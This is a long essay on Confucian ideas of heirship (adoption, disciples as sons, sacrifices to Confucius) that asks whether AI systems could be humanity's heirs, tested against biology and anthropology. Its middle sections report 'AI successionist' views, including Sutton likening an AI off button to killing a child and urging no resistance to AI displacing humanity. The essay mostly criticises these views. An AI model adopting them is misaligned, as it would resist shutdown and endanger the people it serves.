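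Yi's fault was presumably that he taught a man of bad character. Zizhuo Ruzi had neither chosen nor taught his pursuer, and his safety depended on whom his own pupil had chosen to teach. He guessed correctly about the pursuer, but few teachers could rely on such a guess over many generations.

### The wasp and the caterpillar

In the ode "Xiao wan" from the *Book of Poetry*, a wasp carries off a caterpillar's young on its back. The poet compares this to shaping a child, and tells his listener to teach his sons so that they become good like him. Readers took the lines to mean that the wasp raised another insect's young as its own, as people thought wasps did, which is why Dong Zhongshu could cite them on behalf of the man who had brought up a foundling.

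Yang Xiong (53 BCE–18 CE), a philosopher and poet of the Han dynasty, applied the comparison to students. In his *Model Sayings* (*Fayan*), a wasp finds a caterpillar's young dying and prays over it, "Be like me, be like me." After a while the young one becomes like the wasp. Yang Xiong then exclaims at how quickly the seventy disciples became like Confucius.

Yang Xiong's word for "be like" is *xiao*, as in *buxiao* ("not resembling"), the usual term for an unworthy son and the one Mencius uses for the sons of Yao and Shun. Yang Xiong attributes to students the resemblance that people hoped to see in sons. In his version, the caterpillar has nothing in common with the wasp beforehand, so the resemblance comes entirely from teaching. This is an even stronger claim than heirship by nurture, which requires the child to become a son but not to become similar.

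Tao Hongjing (456–536), a Daoist scholar and physician, observed how wasps raise their young. In his commentary on a handbook of medicines, he describes a thin-waisted black wasp that builds mud cells in people's houses. It lays an egg the size of a millet grain in a cell, adds ten or more spiders as food for its young, and seals the cell. Another kind nests in reeds and stores green caterpillars for the same purpose. Tao says the story that wasps turn caterpillars into their own young is false, and wonders why Confucius, the supposed editor of the *Poetry*, let it stand. In the twelfth century another writer on medicines, Kou Zongshi, broke open a nest and found the wasp's egg with the caterpillars.

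So the wasp has young of its own and feeds the caterpillar to them. This removes an argument from nature that supporters of adoption liked to use, but it doesn't refute Dong Zhongshu, since the man in his case really had raised the foundling. Nor does it show that students cannot come to resemble their teachers. People still called an adopted son a "caterpillar child" (*mingling zi*), especially if he came from another surname. Some adoptions were uncomfortably similar to what the wasp really does, since a family might take in a boy mainly so that he would one day feed its dead with offerings.

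Yang Xiong had a personal reason to think about students and sons. He writes in the *Model Sayings* that his son, at nine, could discuss his most difficult book with him, but the boy died young. Hou Ba, a student, lived and studied with Yang Xiong. According to the *History of the Han*, when Yang Xiong died, Hou Ba built his grave mound and mourned him for three years, as a son would for a father.

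### Sacrificing to Confucius

Hou Ba mourned a man he had known. Scholars also made offerings to Confucius more than a thousand years after his death, which was harder to justify. In the *Analects*, Confucius calls it flattery to sacrifice to a spirit that is not one's own. If the shared-descent rule holds, a stranger's offerings are also useless. Yet by the Song dynasty, government schools all over China held regular sacrifices to Confucius, and very few of the scholars who took part belonged to his family, the Kong.

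The *Discourses of the States* (*Guoyu*), an early collection of speeches, includes an argument for basing sacrifices on merit. When a seabird settles outside the east gate of Lu's capital for three days, Zang Wenzhong, Shusun's example of a man whose words had lasted, tells the people to sacrifice to it. A wise man called Zhan Qin objects that the sage kings allowed sacrifices to those who had given the people good laws, died doing their duty, secured the state by hard work or protected it from great disasters. He says the bird has done none of these things and has probably come ashore to escape trouble at sea. Zang admits his mistake and has the speech written down.

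Zhan Qin's argument explains why people should thank Confucius but not how the thanks reach him. Zhu Xi (1130–1200) also had to explain how they do, because he held the theory of *qi* that his student Chen Chun used to exclude adopted strangers.

In a conversation his students recorded, Zhu Xi says that the Way and the achievements of the sages last for ten thousand generations. He says that someone who now practises the sages' Way and passes on their mind has taken up their burden, so his *qi* connects with theirs. People surely would not go to the trouble of all the dishes and ceremonies in the school sacrifices, he argues, if nothing were there. He compares scholars with a family's sons, whose minds connect with their ancestors' minds when they take up the estate their ancestors built.

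Zhu Xi acted on this belief. When he opened a new academy in 1194, he sacrificed to Confucius and a group of later thinkers, including his own teacher, Li Tong.

His explanation is hard to reconcile with Chen Chun's story of the butcher's son. If a scholar can connect his *qi* with that of a long-dead sage by taking up the sage's work, it is hard to see why a devoted son could not do the same by taking up his adoptive father's work. Zhu Xi could reply that a sage's achievements belong to everyone, while a private family's dead concern only that family. He held that a feudal lord should not sacrifice to heaven and earth because he had no proper connection with them, and he could likewise say that a stranger has no proper connection with another family's ancestors. But this reply assumes that adoption does not create a proper connection, which is exactly what people disagreed about.

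Unlike an ancestor's place in a family, a place earned by merit can be taken away if later generations decide that the man never deserved it. In 1084 the Song court admitted Yang Xiong, Han Yu and Xunzi, another early Confucian, to the temple where officials sacrificed to Confucius. In the 1390s the first Ming emperor expelled Yang Xiong because he had served a usurper more than thirteen centuries earlier. Xunzi lost his place in 1530.

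### Students and sons

Confucians often compared teachers with fathers, but they had reasons to keep the two roles separate. In 4A18, eight chapters before the passage on posterity, Mencius says that in ancient times men exchanged sons and taught each other's. A father who teaches his own son has to correct him and grows angry when he fails, and the son notices that his father does not live up to the lesson either. In 4B30 Mencius defends a man named Kuang Zhang, who had fallen out with his father by urging him to be good. Mencius says that friends may do this, but that it destroys affection between father and son. On this view a boy needs a teacher as well as a father, because each can do things for him that would damage the relationship if the other did them.

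When Confucius died, his disciples didn't know what mourning to wear, according to the *Book of Rites*. Zigong reminded them that Confucius had mourned his favourite disciple, Yan Hui, as he would a son, but without mourning dress. He proposed that they mourn Confucius as they would a father, also without the dress. They grieved for him as for a father, and for as long, but didn't wear the dress that marked kinship. Brewminate similarly describes Confucius after his death as a fatherlike figure whose followers still distinguished discipleship from blood.

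The disciples had more trouble over who should succeed Confucius. In 3A4 Mencius recalls that three of them wanted to serve You Ruo as they had served Confucius, because You Ruo resembled him. Zengzi refused, saying that nothing could surpass the Master's purity. Resemblance, which Yang Xiong thought the mark of a good disciple, was therefore not enough to make You Ruo the successor. By the third century BCE the philosopher Han Fei counted eight rival schools of Confucians, each claiming to have the real teaching. A family, by contrast, could usually say who its heir was, even when some members would have preferred someone else.

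Confucius also had a family line. His only son died before him but left a son, Zisi. According to Sima Qian, Mencius studied with a follower of Zisi, so for a short time the teaching and the bloodline ran through the same person. Later the two lines separated, and the state supported both. From 1055 to 1935 the head of the Kong family held the title Duke Yansheng, "continuing the sage", and presided over the sacrifices at Qufu, Confucius's home town. In theory any scholar who lived by the Way also continued the sage, but no court would have given him the title for doing so.

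According to the Kong family's records, in 913 Kong Mo, whose ancestors had been servants of the family and had taken its surname, murdered the heir and seized his position. He held it until 930, when the emperor had him executed and restored the position to the murdered heir's son, whose mother's relatives had hidden him. The family had other reasons to want Kong Mo gone because of the murder, but it has also refused ever since to count his descendants as real Kongs.

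The two kinds of succession conflicted in the temple of Confucius. Yan Hui, Zengzi and Zisi had places of honour in the main hall for their contributions to the teaching. Their fathers, who had also learned from Confucius, sat in the side galleries, so the sons received offerings in a higher place than their fathers did. In 1530 the Jiajing emperor, who had already fought his officials over his own father, had a separate shrine built for the fathers of the sages, with Confucius's father in the chief place. This preserved the ranking by merit and spared the sons an offence against filial piety.

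As that shrine shows, a teacher's followers can sacrifice to his parents, but most do not. Confucius's father received offerings from the state two thousand years after his death because his son was Confucius. A disciple carries on his teacher, whereas a man owes the duty in 4A26 to his parents and their ancestors. Students can take over a teacher's work better than many sons could, and if Zhu Xi is right their offerings reach him, but they do not continue his parents' bodies or give him a marriage. The case for treating them as heirs is strongest when the teacher's work came from his father, because they may then complete the father's work too.

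Han Yu did not treat the transmission of the Way as a replacement for a family. In his lament for his nephew Laocheng, he remembers that each of them was the only man left in his generation to carry on the family, and he asks to raise Laocheng's son along with his own. He was grieving for the family line as well as for Laocheng himself.

Sima Qian writes that Confucius taught the *Book of Changes* to his disciple Shang Qu, and he names the teachers who handed it down from Shang Qu to the Han dynasty. He also tells a story about Shang Qu's family. Shang Qu had no son, so his mother arranged for him to take another wife. When Confucius wanted to send him to Qi, she asked him to let her son stay. Confucius told her not to worry, because Shang Qu would have five sons after he turned forty. He did not tell her that a man with such a teaching to pass on needed no sons.

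## The claim that AI systems are humanity's descendants

Confucians compared students with sons but kept the two roles apart, whereas some well-known AI researchers and futurists would count machines that take over human learning and culture as our children. Several conclude that we should be content to let these machines succeed us.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the idea famous in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that machines still needed as much care as newborns, but that within a century they would become as complex as people and then surpass them. Culture has so far depended on human beings, but Moravec thought that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would no longer be needed. He wrote of a world in which humanity's "own artificial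 progeny" had usurped it, but denied that this meant oblivion. He also regretted that much of what people work to learn dies with them, though their genes usually survive in children and relatives.

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, says in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". He was arguing against people who wanted to pause or shut down AI research. He thinks they fear AI because humans evolved to fear powerful strangers living alongside them. In his view, this instinct is misplaced here because natural selection favours caring for one's descendants, however strange they are.

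Hanson's argument depends on an unusual definition of a person's "genes" as whatever parts of that person code for their own behaviour and their descendants'. These were mostly in DNA for billions of years, but he says that most human "genes" have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. Developers now give AI systems tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and those systems will tend to pass these tendencies on when they help build better systems. Hanson concludes that AIs will carry our "genes".

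Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award, the highest in his field, insists less on the word. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as something other than us and be horrified, and he encouraged people to think positively about it.

Put as premises, the argument from descent is:

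1. A descendant of ours is anything that we cause to exist and that inherits our traits.
2. We cause AI systems to exist.
3. AI systems inherit our culture, and our culture is one of our traits.
4. So AI systems are our descendants.

People disagree about whether inheriting a culture is enough to make AI systems humanity's descendants, and about how much of human culture these systems inherit.

### Genes and culture

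*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post replying to Hanson, objects that he conflates different kinds of inheritance. Humans have several lines of inheritance, each with its own generations, including DNA and memes, the ideas and habits that people pick up from one another. AI systems will probably inherit from our memes, but they won't inherit our DNA unless someone goes to considerable trouble to preserve it. The post adds that Hanson's use of "descendants" is loose enough to include the gut bacteria a person excretes.

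The bacteria are a crude example, but the objection is a good one. The instinct to favour one's descendants evolved because it helped copies of DNA to spread, so it gives us no reason to favour machines, which have no DNA. Hanson could reply that culture now matters more than DNA in human evolution. Even if it does, that doesn't settle which of the two we should care about when they conflict. Natural selection is a poor guide to conduct anyway, since few people think that a man ought to donate sperm as often as he can, even though doing so would spread his DNA.

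The same blog attributes the modern fall in birth rates to memes, because people who put resources into learning and spreading ideas have less left for raising babies. If that is even partly right, a culture can flourish while the families who carry it die out, which is a reason not to use the same word for those who continue a culture and those who continue a family.

Hanson also compares AI with the settlement of space. He imagines someone who wants to keep everybody on Earth for fear that people in space will one day outnumber and perhaps kill those who stayed behind. He calls this a mistake, because no space people exist yet and those who come to exist will be our descendants. But settlers' children would be descendants by birth, so the two cases are alike only to someone who already accepts that AI systems are descendants. Hanson also allows that hostility might make sense for people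 who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space. Almost everyone is in that position with AI, since their grandchildren will be human and will have to live beside machines that may think much faster.

None of this rules out cultural descent. People have long treated adopted children as their own, and Han Yu traced the Way from Yao to Mencius mostly through men who were not related. But Han Yu still wanted someone to carry on his own family. A person can accept that AI systems inherit our culture and still think that humanity needs children, so Hanson needs a further argument that cultural descendants can stand in for biological ones.

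### Books, tools and minds

If anything that we make and that carries our culture is a descendant, then so is a printed copy of the *Analects*. This is a problem for some of the more optimistic versions of the argument. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel reports that a researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived. He said this over drinks after a symposium in New York in September 2025, and his reason was that developers had trained AI on human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. By that standard, it would also live on in a library after everyone had died.

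The natural reply is that a library has no mind. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) writes that our first tools, sticks and stones, were nothing like us, but that many tools now resemble us and are beginning to have minds. He expected robots to develop through four generations of about ten years each. The first would have the brain power of a reptile and, in most jobs, the personality of a washing machine. The second would learn from reward and punishment, as circus animals do. The third would try out actions in a simulation of the world first, and the fourth would reason like people and design its own successors. Sutton also stresses that an AI system, unlike a building people have designed, can itself design things, including other AI systems.

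This reply excludes books and hammers by adding to the first premise. A descendant must also have a mind, and perhaps be able to produce descendants of its own. This is reasonable, since we would expect the same of a child, but it makes the conclusion depend on whether AI systems have minds.

One weakness in Moravec's case is that two things can become alike without either inheriting anything from the other, as the wings of birds and bats did. He expected robots to resemble animals and then people because robotics was adding abilities in roughly the order evolution had. Language models are better candidates for inheritance than his robots, because they learned to write as people do by training on what people had written.

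### How deep the likeness goes

A system can produce a moving letter about love without loving anyone. The philosopher John Searle made the point more generally in his Chinese Room argument, which holds that a machine could carry on a conversation without understanding any of it, and so would only simulate intelligence. In *Philosophizing in the Era of AI* (2025), the Korean philosopher Heisook Kim summarises this argument and then sets it aside. Kim thinks it may not matter much whether a robot companion's feelings are genuine, because we can never be certain of another person's feelings either.

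A robot that only seems to care about a lonely widower might still give him the companionship he needs. But someone who hopes that love or friendship will outlast humanity wants machines that feel them. Convincing imitations would not fulfill that hope, even if no humans were left to be disappointed.

Hanson could answer that children often fail to take after their parents and are still their children. Dan Zhu did not take after Yao, and nobody doubted that he was Yao's son. But Dan Zhu was Yao's son by birth, so he did not have to resemble him. An AI system is not our child by birth, so on the argument from descent, its claim to be our descendant rests entirely on its likeness to us. That claim weakens if the likeness turns out to be superficial or fades.

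People who argue that AI systems are our descendants also give reasons to expect their resemblance to us to fade. Hanson wants us to free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become. Sutton looks forward to AIs that design other AIs, and thinks that understanding how intelligence works will let us change it in new ways and at new speeds. Moravec imagined that after 2100 the solar system would fill with superintelligent beings who continually rebuilt themselves. He thought they would rarely alter their "constitutions" of basic principles, but that even these would evolve over time as the less effective ones died out.

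Moravec still expected most of these beings to behave decently, because they would live for a very long time and remember everything, so a reputation for cheating would lose them a lot of business. He may be right, but beings from another star would have the same reason to behave well. If Moravec's beings are decent only for that reason, their decency isn't evidence that they inherited it from us.

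### Choosing to call them offspring

Sutton thinks that AI or AI-augmented humans will succeed us, whatever we call them. He told Patel that this is inevitable because no government or shared outlook unites humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

Patel accepted all four steps. But the steps would apply equally to intelligent machines from another planet, so they do not show that our successors will be our offspring. King Wu, for example, succeeded the last Shang king by overthrowing him and was not his son.

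Another part of Sutton's account makes AI systems seem less like children. He distinguishes things that replicate from things that someone designs. People replicate, and they can have intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works. He says AI systems are designed and will come to consist of intelligence that we do understand. Patel, however, described AIs as entities we don't fully understand. This fits language models, since nobody chose their billions of parameters one by one. In this respect, today's systems resemble children more than Sutton's theory suggests.

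Sutton draws practical conclusions from the comparison. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which he asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Most would be horrified, but they would be just as horrified if the button turned off a stranger's child, because it would still kill someone. Whether turning off an AI system is anything like killing depends on what the system is, not on whether we call it a child. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said that he didn't think human DNA was sacred. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist the succession.

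Patel objected to the appeal to kinship. Nazis were human, he said, but we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we learned that they would be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over the world, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar would have been wise to ask what was coming next.

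Patel then used the comparison with children to argue that we could try to give AI good values. Parents should not plan their children's whole careers, he said, but they do try to give them good values in case they end up with power. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. Sutton accepted the comparison and added that any change should be voluntary. This concession is important because if change must be voluntary, people are entitled to refuse a successor, and it is hard to see how they could do that if they should not resist.

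Some people may like calling AI systems our children because it makes the frightening prospect of being replaced by them easier to bear. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that ideas that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve the pain of thinking about AI's risks. The word "child" is well suited to this because nearly everyone hopes their children will outlive them. This explanation does not make the belief false, but it is a reason to be careful with a word that can make a decision to let something replace us seem like an ordinary event in family life.

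### The dispute over "AI successionism"

In 2025 and 2026 this view acquired a name and drew much criticism. Vox defines AI successionists as people who think AI is our "rightful heir". They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even align them with human values, and that we should hand the world over to them even if we go extinct.

The New York symposium that Samuel attended was about creating a "Worthy Successor". People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread consciousness much further and have better experiences than any of ours.

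Faggella's argument differs from Hanson's, although both make AI the successor. If only the flame matters, its next carrier need not be our descendant, and the same reasoning would equally support handing the world to a superior species from elsewhere. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Their reasoning doesn't require the AIs to be our descendants either, since it favors whichever beings would be happiest, even if they call those beings our heirs.

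Samuel mainly objects that nothing is valuable from a cosmic vantage point, since things are always valuable to someone, and human beings are valuable to themselves. She agrees with the successionists that people will not stay the same for a million years, and thinks humanists need a better account of which changes to accept.

The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the term "AI successionism", which the statistician Olle Häggström had also been using. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the term draws attention to one way of replacing humanity and away from another that is more popular in Silicon Valley. AI successionists want to build separate machines that displace us, as an invasive species does on an island. Many of their opponents also want posthumans to take over, but they want to become those posthumans themselves, by enhancing their bodies,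 merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. This would radically change our evolutionary lineage, whereas Torres describes the digital beings that AI successionists want to build as "not otherwise evolutionarily related to us".

Torres does not argue for that last phrase, and Hanson would reject it, because he counts culture as part of evolution. But the distinction matters for any claim about heirs. If a woman could survive as an upload of her mind, she would not need an heir to take her place. If parents altered their children's genes a little in each generation, the children would still be theirs by birth. So the argument from descent is needed only for machines that no human being has turned into.

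Moravec thought it depended on one's point of view whether humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new. His own forecast suggests a firmer distinction, at least at first, between two kinds of beings in the solar system. Ex-humans would be people who had given up their legal standing as humans, and their right to live on Earth, in order to rebuild themselves without limits. Ex-companies would be the space divisions of automated firms that had gone out of business. Only the ex-humans would have had human parents. Moravec expected the two kinds to trade designs until their origins were hard to make out, so after a few centuries nobody might be able to tell which beings had come from a human family.

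Torres thinks ordinary people would die out in either case, because posthumans would have no use for them and would want the resources they consumed. But in *The penalty of Adams*, a review of books by Adam Becker and Adam Kirsch, Ćirković (2026) calls the symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve humans, and many would say this is the opposite of wanting to be rid of humans.

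In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us. His comparison is bleaker than Moravec's, since an operating system does not take after its bootloader.

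A month later, David Shapiro (2026) explained in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* why he had stopped believing in humanity's replacement. He still thinks that machines will surpass people in almost every ability that matters, but denies that they must therefore take over. He asks by what standard anyone has judged humanity inferior and unworthy of preservation. He also thinks that people might use superintelligence to perfect the human form instead of abandoning it. His claim that no investor would pay for humanity's replacement is less convincing, since investors already pay for machines that replace workers at particular jobs. He also admits that people could hand over control through many small compromises, though he doubts that they will.

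### Confucian writers on AI

Nicolas Berggruen, Heisook Kim, Bongrae Seok and Li Chenyang have used Confucian ideas to think about AI and humanity's future. None applies Mencius 4A26 to AI or asks whether an AI system could be an heir.

In *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?*, Berggruen, who chairs a research institute named after him, calls AIs "our progeny" and says that they reflect our culture and, indirectly, our genes. He proposes that we instil filial piety in them, and cites Confucius's complaint about people who feed their parents without respecting them. He wants AIs to respect humanity as a whole and to turn to their elders at least occasionally for wisdom and even love. He hopes that this will keep them from killing us. He expects humans and machines to merge, and wants both to survive as parts of a single system.

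Sutton's question about the off button concerns what parents owe their children. Berggruen considers what children owe their parents, which is much closer to Mencius, but he leaves out two parts of filial piety. The first is that a good son argues with a father who is about to do wrong, so a filial AI would sometimes have to oppose the people it revered. The second is the duty to continue the parents' line, which in 4A26 falls on the child. If AI systems really were humanity's children, that duty would fall on them, and an AI that let humanity die out would hardly be filial merely because it had outlived us.

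Kim expects AI to take on roles like those of family members or partners, perhaps more fully than pets do now. She compares how AI might acquire virtues with how children learn them. A system trained on Korean, for example, has to master the honorifics that show respect for elders. She asks how people can live with such machines and teach them to behave well, but does not discuss what would happen if the machines outlived the family.

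Confucius said that a superior man is not a vessel, meaning a tool with a limited use. Seok (2024) acknowledges in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* that this seems to exclude a machine. Seok answers that developers should give an AI system a particular role and let it learn the duties that go with it, as people do, instead of trying to program virtue as a list of rules. Seok suggests the roles of friend, adviser and companion, but not that of son, whose duties Confucians described in detail.

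Li Chenyang uses the "end of humanity" to mean the end of its special status, not of the species. Copernicus took away our place at the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that we had evolved from other animals, and AI is now taking away our claim to be the most intelligent beings. Li does not mourn this, because he doubts that humans ever had a fixed essence to lose. He also argues that Mencius distinguished people from beasts by a heart that cannot bear others' suffering, not by biological species. AI systems could therefore enter the moral community if their makers gave them something that worked like such a heart.

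Li then asks how Confucians should treat AI systems. Mencius says in 7A45 that the superior man is affectionate towards his family, humane towards people in general, and sparing in his use of things. Li thinks advanced AI systems deserve more than the care we owe to things, and that some of them could qualify for the humane treatment we owe to people. He does not suggest that they belong with the family. He also wants their main purpose to be benefiting humanity, and would let them pursue their own good only as far as that purpose allows.

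## Whether AI systems meet the tests of heirship

Li Chenyang would admit some AI systems to the moral community but not to the family. Whether one could take an heir's place in humanity's line depends on what an heir has to be, and Confucians disagreed about that. Their disputes over adoption, students and sacrifices contain five tests:

1. Bodily descent: the heir's body came from the bodies of those he succeeds. A daughter's son passes.
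2. Shared kind: the heir belongs to the same kind as they do, which in a family meant the male line. A brother's son passes, but a daughter's son fails.
3. Raising and acceptance: they brought the heir up and treated him as their child. Dong Zhongshu's foundling passes.
4. Acquired likeness: the heir has come to resemble them through teaching, as the caterpillar comes to resemble the wasp in Yang Xiong's story.
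5. The heir's duties: he honours and remembers those before him, carries on their work, and makes sure that someone will come after him.

No Confucian demanded all five tests. Chen Chun required an heir to be of the same kind, while Dong Zhongshu relied on upbringing. The sons of Yao and Shun were unlike their fathers but still continued their families.

When the line is humanity's, shared kind has to mean being human rather than sharing a surname, because humanity has many surnames. Every human foundling then passes this test, including the butcher's son whom Chen Chun wanted to exclude.

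### Reproduction in biology

Philosophers of biology have tried to define bodily descent more exactly. James Griesemer describes reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is a part of a parent that can become a new organism, such as a seed. "Material overlap" means that the offspring forms from parts of its parent, rather than being a similar object made of other matter. The offspring must also gain the ability to reproduce as it develops. The requirement of material overlap fits Zengzi's description of the body as something that one's parents have left behind.

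Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, finds this definition too narrow. His main counterexample is the retroviruses, a group that includes HIV. A retrovirus makes an infected cell copy the virus's genetic sequence into the cell's own DNA, and the cell later builds new viruses using that copy. The new viruses resemble the old one and inherit its small variations, so retroviruses evolve, but the old virus need not contribute any matter to the new ones. Godfrey-Smith calls this "formal reproduction". He grants that it is unusual and depends on things like cells, which reproduce in the ordinary way. Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, addresses this challenge while still treating heredity and development as a single unit.

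Software is like a retrovirus in this respect. A computer copies a model by writing the model's numbers onto existing hardware. No material from a person or an earlier model goes into the copy, so by Griesemer's definition software cannot be anyone's offspring.

Godfrey-Smith's view is more favourable to software, but it does not count everything that people cause to exist as offspring. He starts from the ordinary idea that offspring are new individuals that owe their existence mainly to specific earlier individuals and are broadly of the same kind as them. This distinguishes offspring from artifacts and waste. He then loosens each condition to fit odd cases in nature, but he still requires knowing who came from whom.

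### Kinship in anthropology

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins looked for a definition of kinship that does not depend on birth. *The Stuff of Kinship* (Carsten, 2018) summarises his answer as "mutuality of being". Kin take part in one another's existence, so what happens to one also happens, in a sense, to the others. Birth can create this bond, but so can sharing food, land or memories.

Carsten did fieldwork in the early 1980s on the Malaysian island of Langkawi, where she lived with a foster family. People there told her that rice turns into blood, so members of a household who eat together come to share blood. They also thought that a foster child who stayed long enough would grow to look like the foster parents, and they noted with approval that Carsten was getting darker and putting on weight. They believed that care could change what a child was made of, whereas Chen Chun treated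 a child's *qi* as fixed by his father.

Shryock (2013), in *It's this, not that*, reports objections to Sahlins, including that "mutuality" makes it easy to forget that kin also exploit, abandon and hate one another. At a lecture, someone asked Sahlins whether master and slave also have mutuality of being. He replied that they do not, or at least not the kind that kinship presupposes. This seems right, but it means that two beings can be closely involved in each other's lives without being kin.

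Shryock's own experience shows that acceptance can be incomplete. The Jordanian Bedouin he lived with treated him as a son and told him, "After forty days, you become one of us." But they also told him that certain cousins in the next village weren't true members of the tribe, because their ancestors had come to it for protection several generations earlier. They said he could write this in his books, but that it would be rude to mention it in front of the cousins.

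Shipton, in *Family Beyond Family*, lists many other ways societies decide who is related, including milk, naming, ritual and legal consent. He argues that what people count as fictive kinship depends on what they count as real kinship. So a being could be humanity's heir by one society's standards and not by another's, even if neither society is wrong about the facts.

### Five possible successors

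It is easier to see what the tests require by applying them to several quite different successors:

- a present language model, such as Claude or GPT
- a brain emulation, meaning software that copies one person's brain closely enough to think and remember as that person did
- a model that learned mainly from other AIs, which wrote its training data and judged its answers
- human beings whom machines have grown from stored embryos and brought up, with no other people around
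- an alien mind that evolved on another planet and has read the library we left behind

The first exists, and developers are moving towards the third. The rest are hypothetical. In the table, "disputed" means the answer depends on how one reads the test or on unsettled facts, and "open" means it depends on what the successor later does.

| Test | Present language model | Brain emulation | Model trained mainly by AIs | Humans from stored embryos | Alien reader |
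|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily descent | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shared kind | No | Disputed | No | Yes | No |
| Raising and acceptance | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed | No |
| Acquired likeness | In part | Yes, by copying | Disputed | Open | Open |
| Heir's duties | Disputed | Open | Disputed | Open | Open |
| Material overlap (Griesemer) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Formal reproduction (Godfrey-Smith) | Disputed | Yes | From other AIs | Yes | No |
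| Mutuality of being (Sahlins) | Disputed | Open | Disputed | Disputed | No |

Some readers will object to the row on shared kind. Mencius says in 6A7 that the sage and we are the same in kind, and Li argues that for Mencius a compassionate heart matters more than species. If so, an AI system with such a heart might be of our kind. Having such a heart might be a good test for moral standing, but it does little to identify humanity's heirs, because an alien that had never heard of us could also pass it.

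### Embryos and emulations

Of the successors in the table, only the humans from stored embryos clearly descend from us. Piotrowska (2017), in *Is 'Assisted Reproduction' Reproduction?*, agrees with most writers on the subject that sharing genes is not enough to make someone a parent, and proposes an account of reproduction based on overlap, development and persistence. A frozen embryo formed from an egg and a sperm, and after thawing it develops as other embryos do, so storage delays its growth without breaking its connection with its parents.

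It is harder to say who the children's parents are by upbringing. Dong Zhongshu ruled in his second judgment that a man who had given away his son was no longer the boy's father. If that ruling applies here, humanity has given up its claim to the children, and they belong to the machines that raised them.

A story in Sima Qian's history suggests a better answer. In his version of the massacre of the Zhao clan, Cheng Ying, a friend of the family, hides the infant Zhao Wu and raises him in the mountains for fifteen years. When the duke restores the clan, Zhao Wu becomes its head. Cheng Ying then kills himself so that he can report to the dead, and Zhao Wu mourns him for three years and sets aside land for sacrifices to him. Because Cheng Ying had raised him on behalf of the Zhao, Zhao Wu could honour him almost as a parent and still be the Zhao heir. Machines that raised human children on humanity's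 behalf would be in much the same position as Cheng Ying, and the children could be grateful to them without becoming their descendants.

The children might still know nothing of us if the machines taught them no human language or history. They would then continue our bodies but resemble us only in the traits they were born with, and they could not carry on work they had never heard of. They could share in our existence, as Sahlins requires, only if the living can share in the existence of the dead. Confucians thought this was possible, but only if someone remembered the dead.

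A brain emulation is almost the reverse. It would start with a human being's memories, habits and loyalties, but none of that person's matter. *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* considers a similar problem in yeast, for which biologists have made synthetic chromosomes. It argues that a synthetic genome cannot belong to the lineage it was modelled on, because it came into existence so differently. By the same reasoning, an emulation would copy a human being without descending from one. Godfrey-Smith's example of retroviruses supports the opposite conclusion, since an emulation has a definite original and takes its structure from it.

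Whether the emulation passes the tests of kind and upbringing is disputed because it is unclear whether it would be the person whose brain it copied. If it is that person, it had human parents who raised it, but the person has survived rather than left an heir. If it is someone new, it can be an heir, but nobody raised it, and the childhood it remembers was someone else's. The emulation therefore cannot pass the tests of kind and upbringing by being the original person and also count as an heir by being someone new.

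### Whether people raise language models

People decide what a language model should learn, correct its answers and try to give it good values. This somewhat resembles bringing up a child, more so than writing a book does. But the foundling in Dong Zhongshu's case gained a father who would hide him from the law. Companies treat their models like products or, at best, servants, selling access to them and retiring them when better ones are ready.

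Some prominent researchers do call AI systems our children, but calling someone family is easy. Shipton describes families in the United States and elsewhere who hire immigrant workers, mostly women, to care for an elderly relative, and who come to speak of them proudly as "family". When the relative dies, these families often drop the workers. A better sign of acceptance is whether the relationship continues after it has stopped being useful.

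Sahlins's standard is also hard to apply to a language model. People can grieve when a company withdraws a model they liked, so what happens to a model can affect them. It is unclear whether what happens to people affects the model, because nobody has established that it feels anything. The relationship is very unequal, and Sahlins did not think mastery could create kinship.

On Godfrey-Smith's view, it is hard to identify a language model's parents. A retrovirus comes from another retrovirus, but a language model learns from the writing of millions of people, most of whom did not know they were contributing. The engineers who trained the model are easier to identify, but it is not a copy of them. So it may have no parents, even in his relaxed sense, although people caused it to exist and shaped it in detail.

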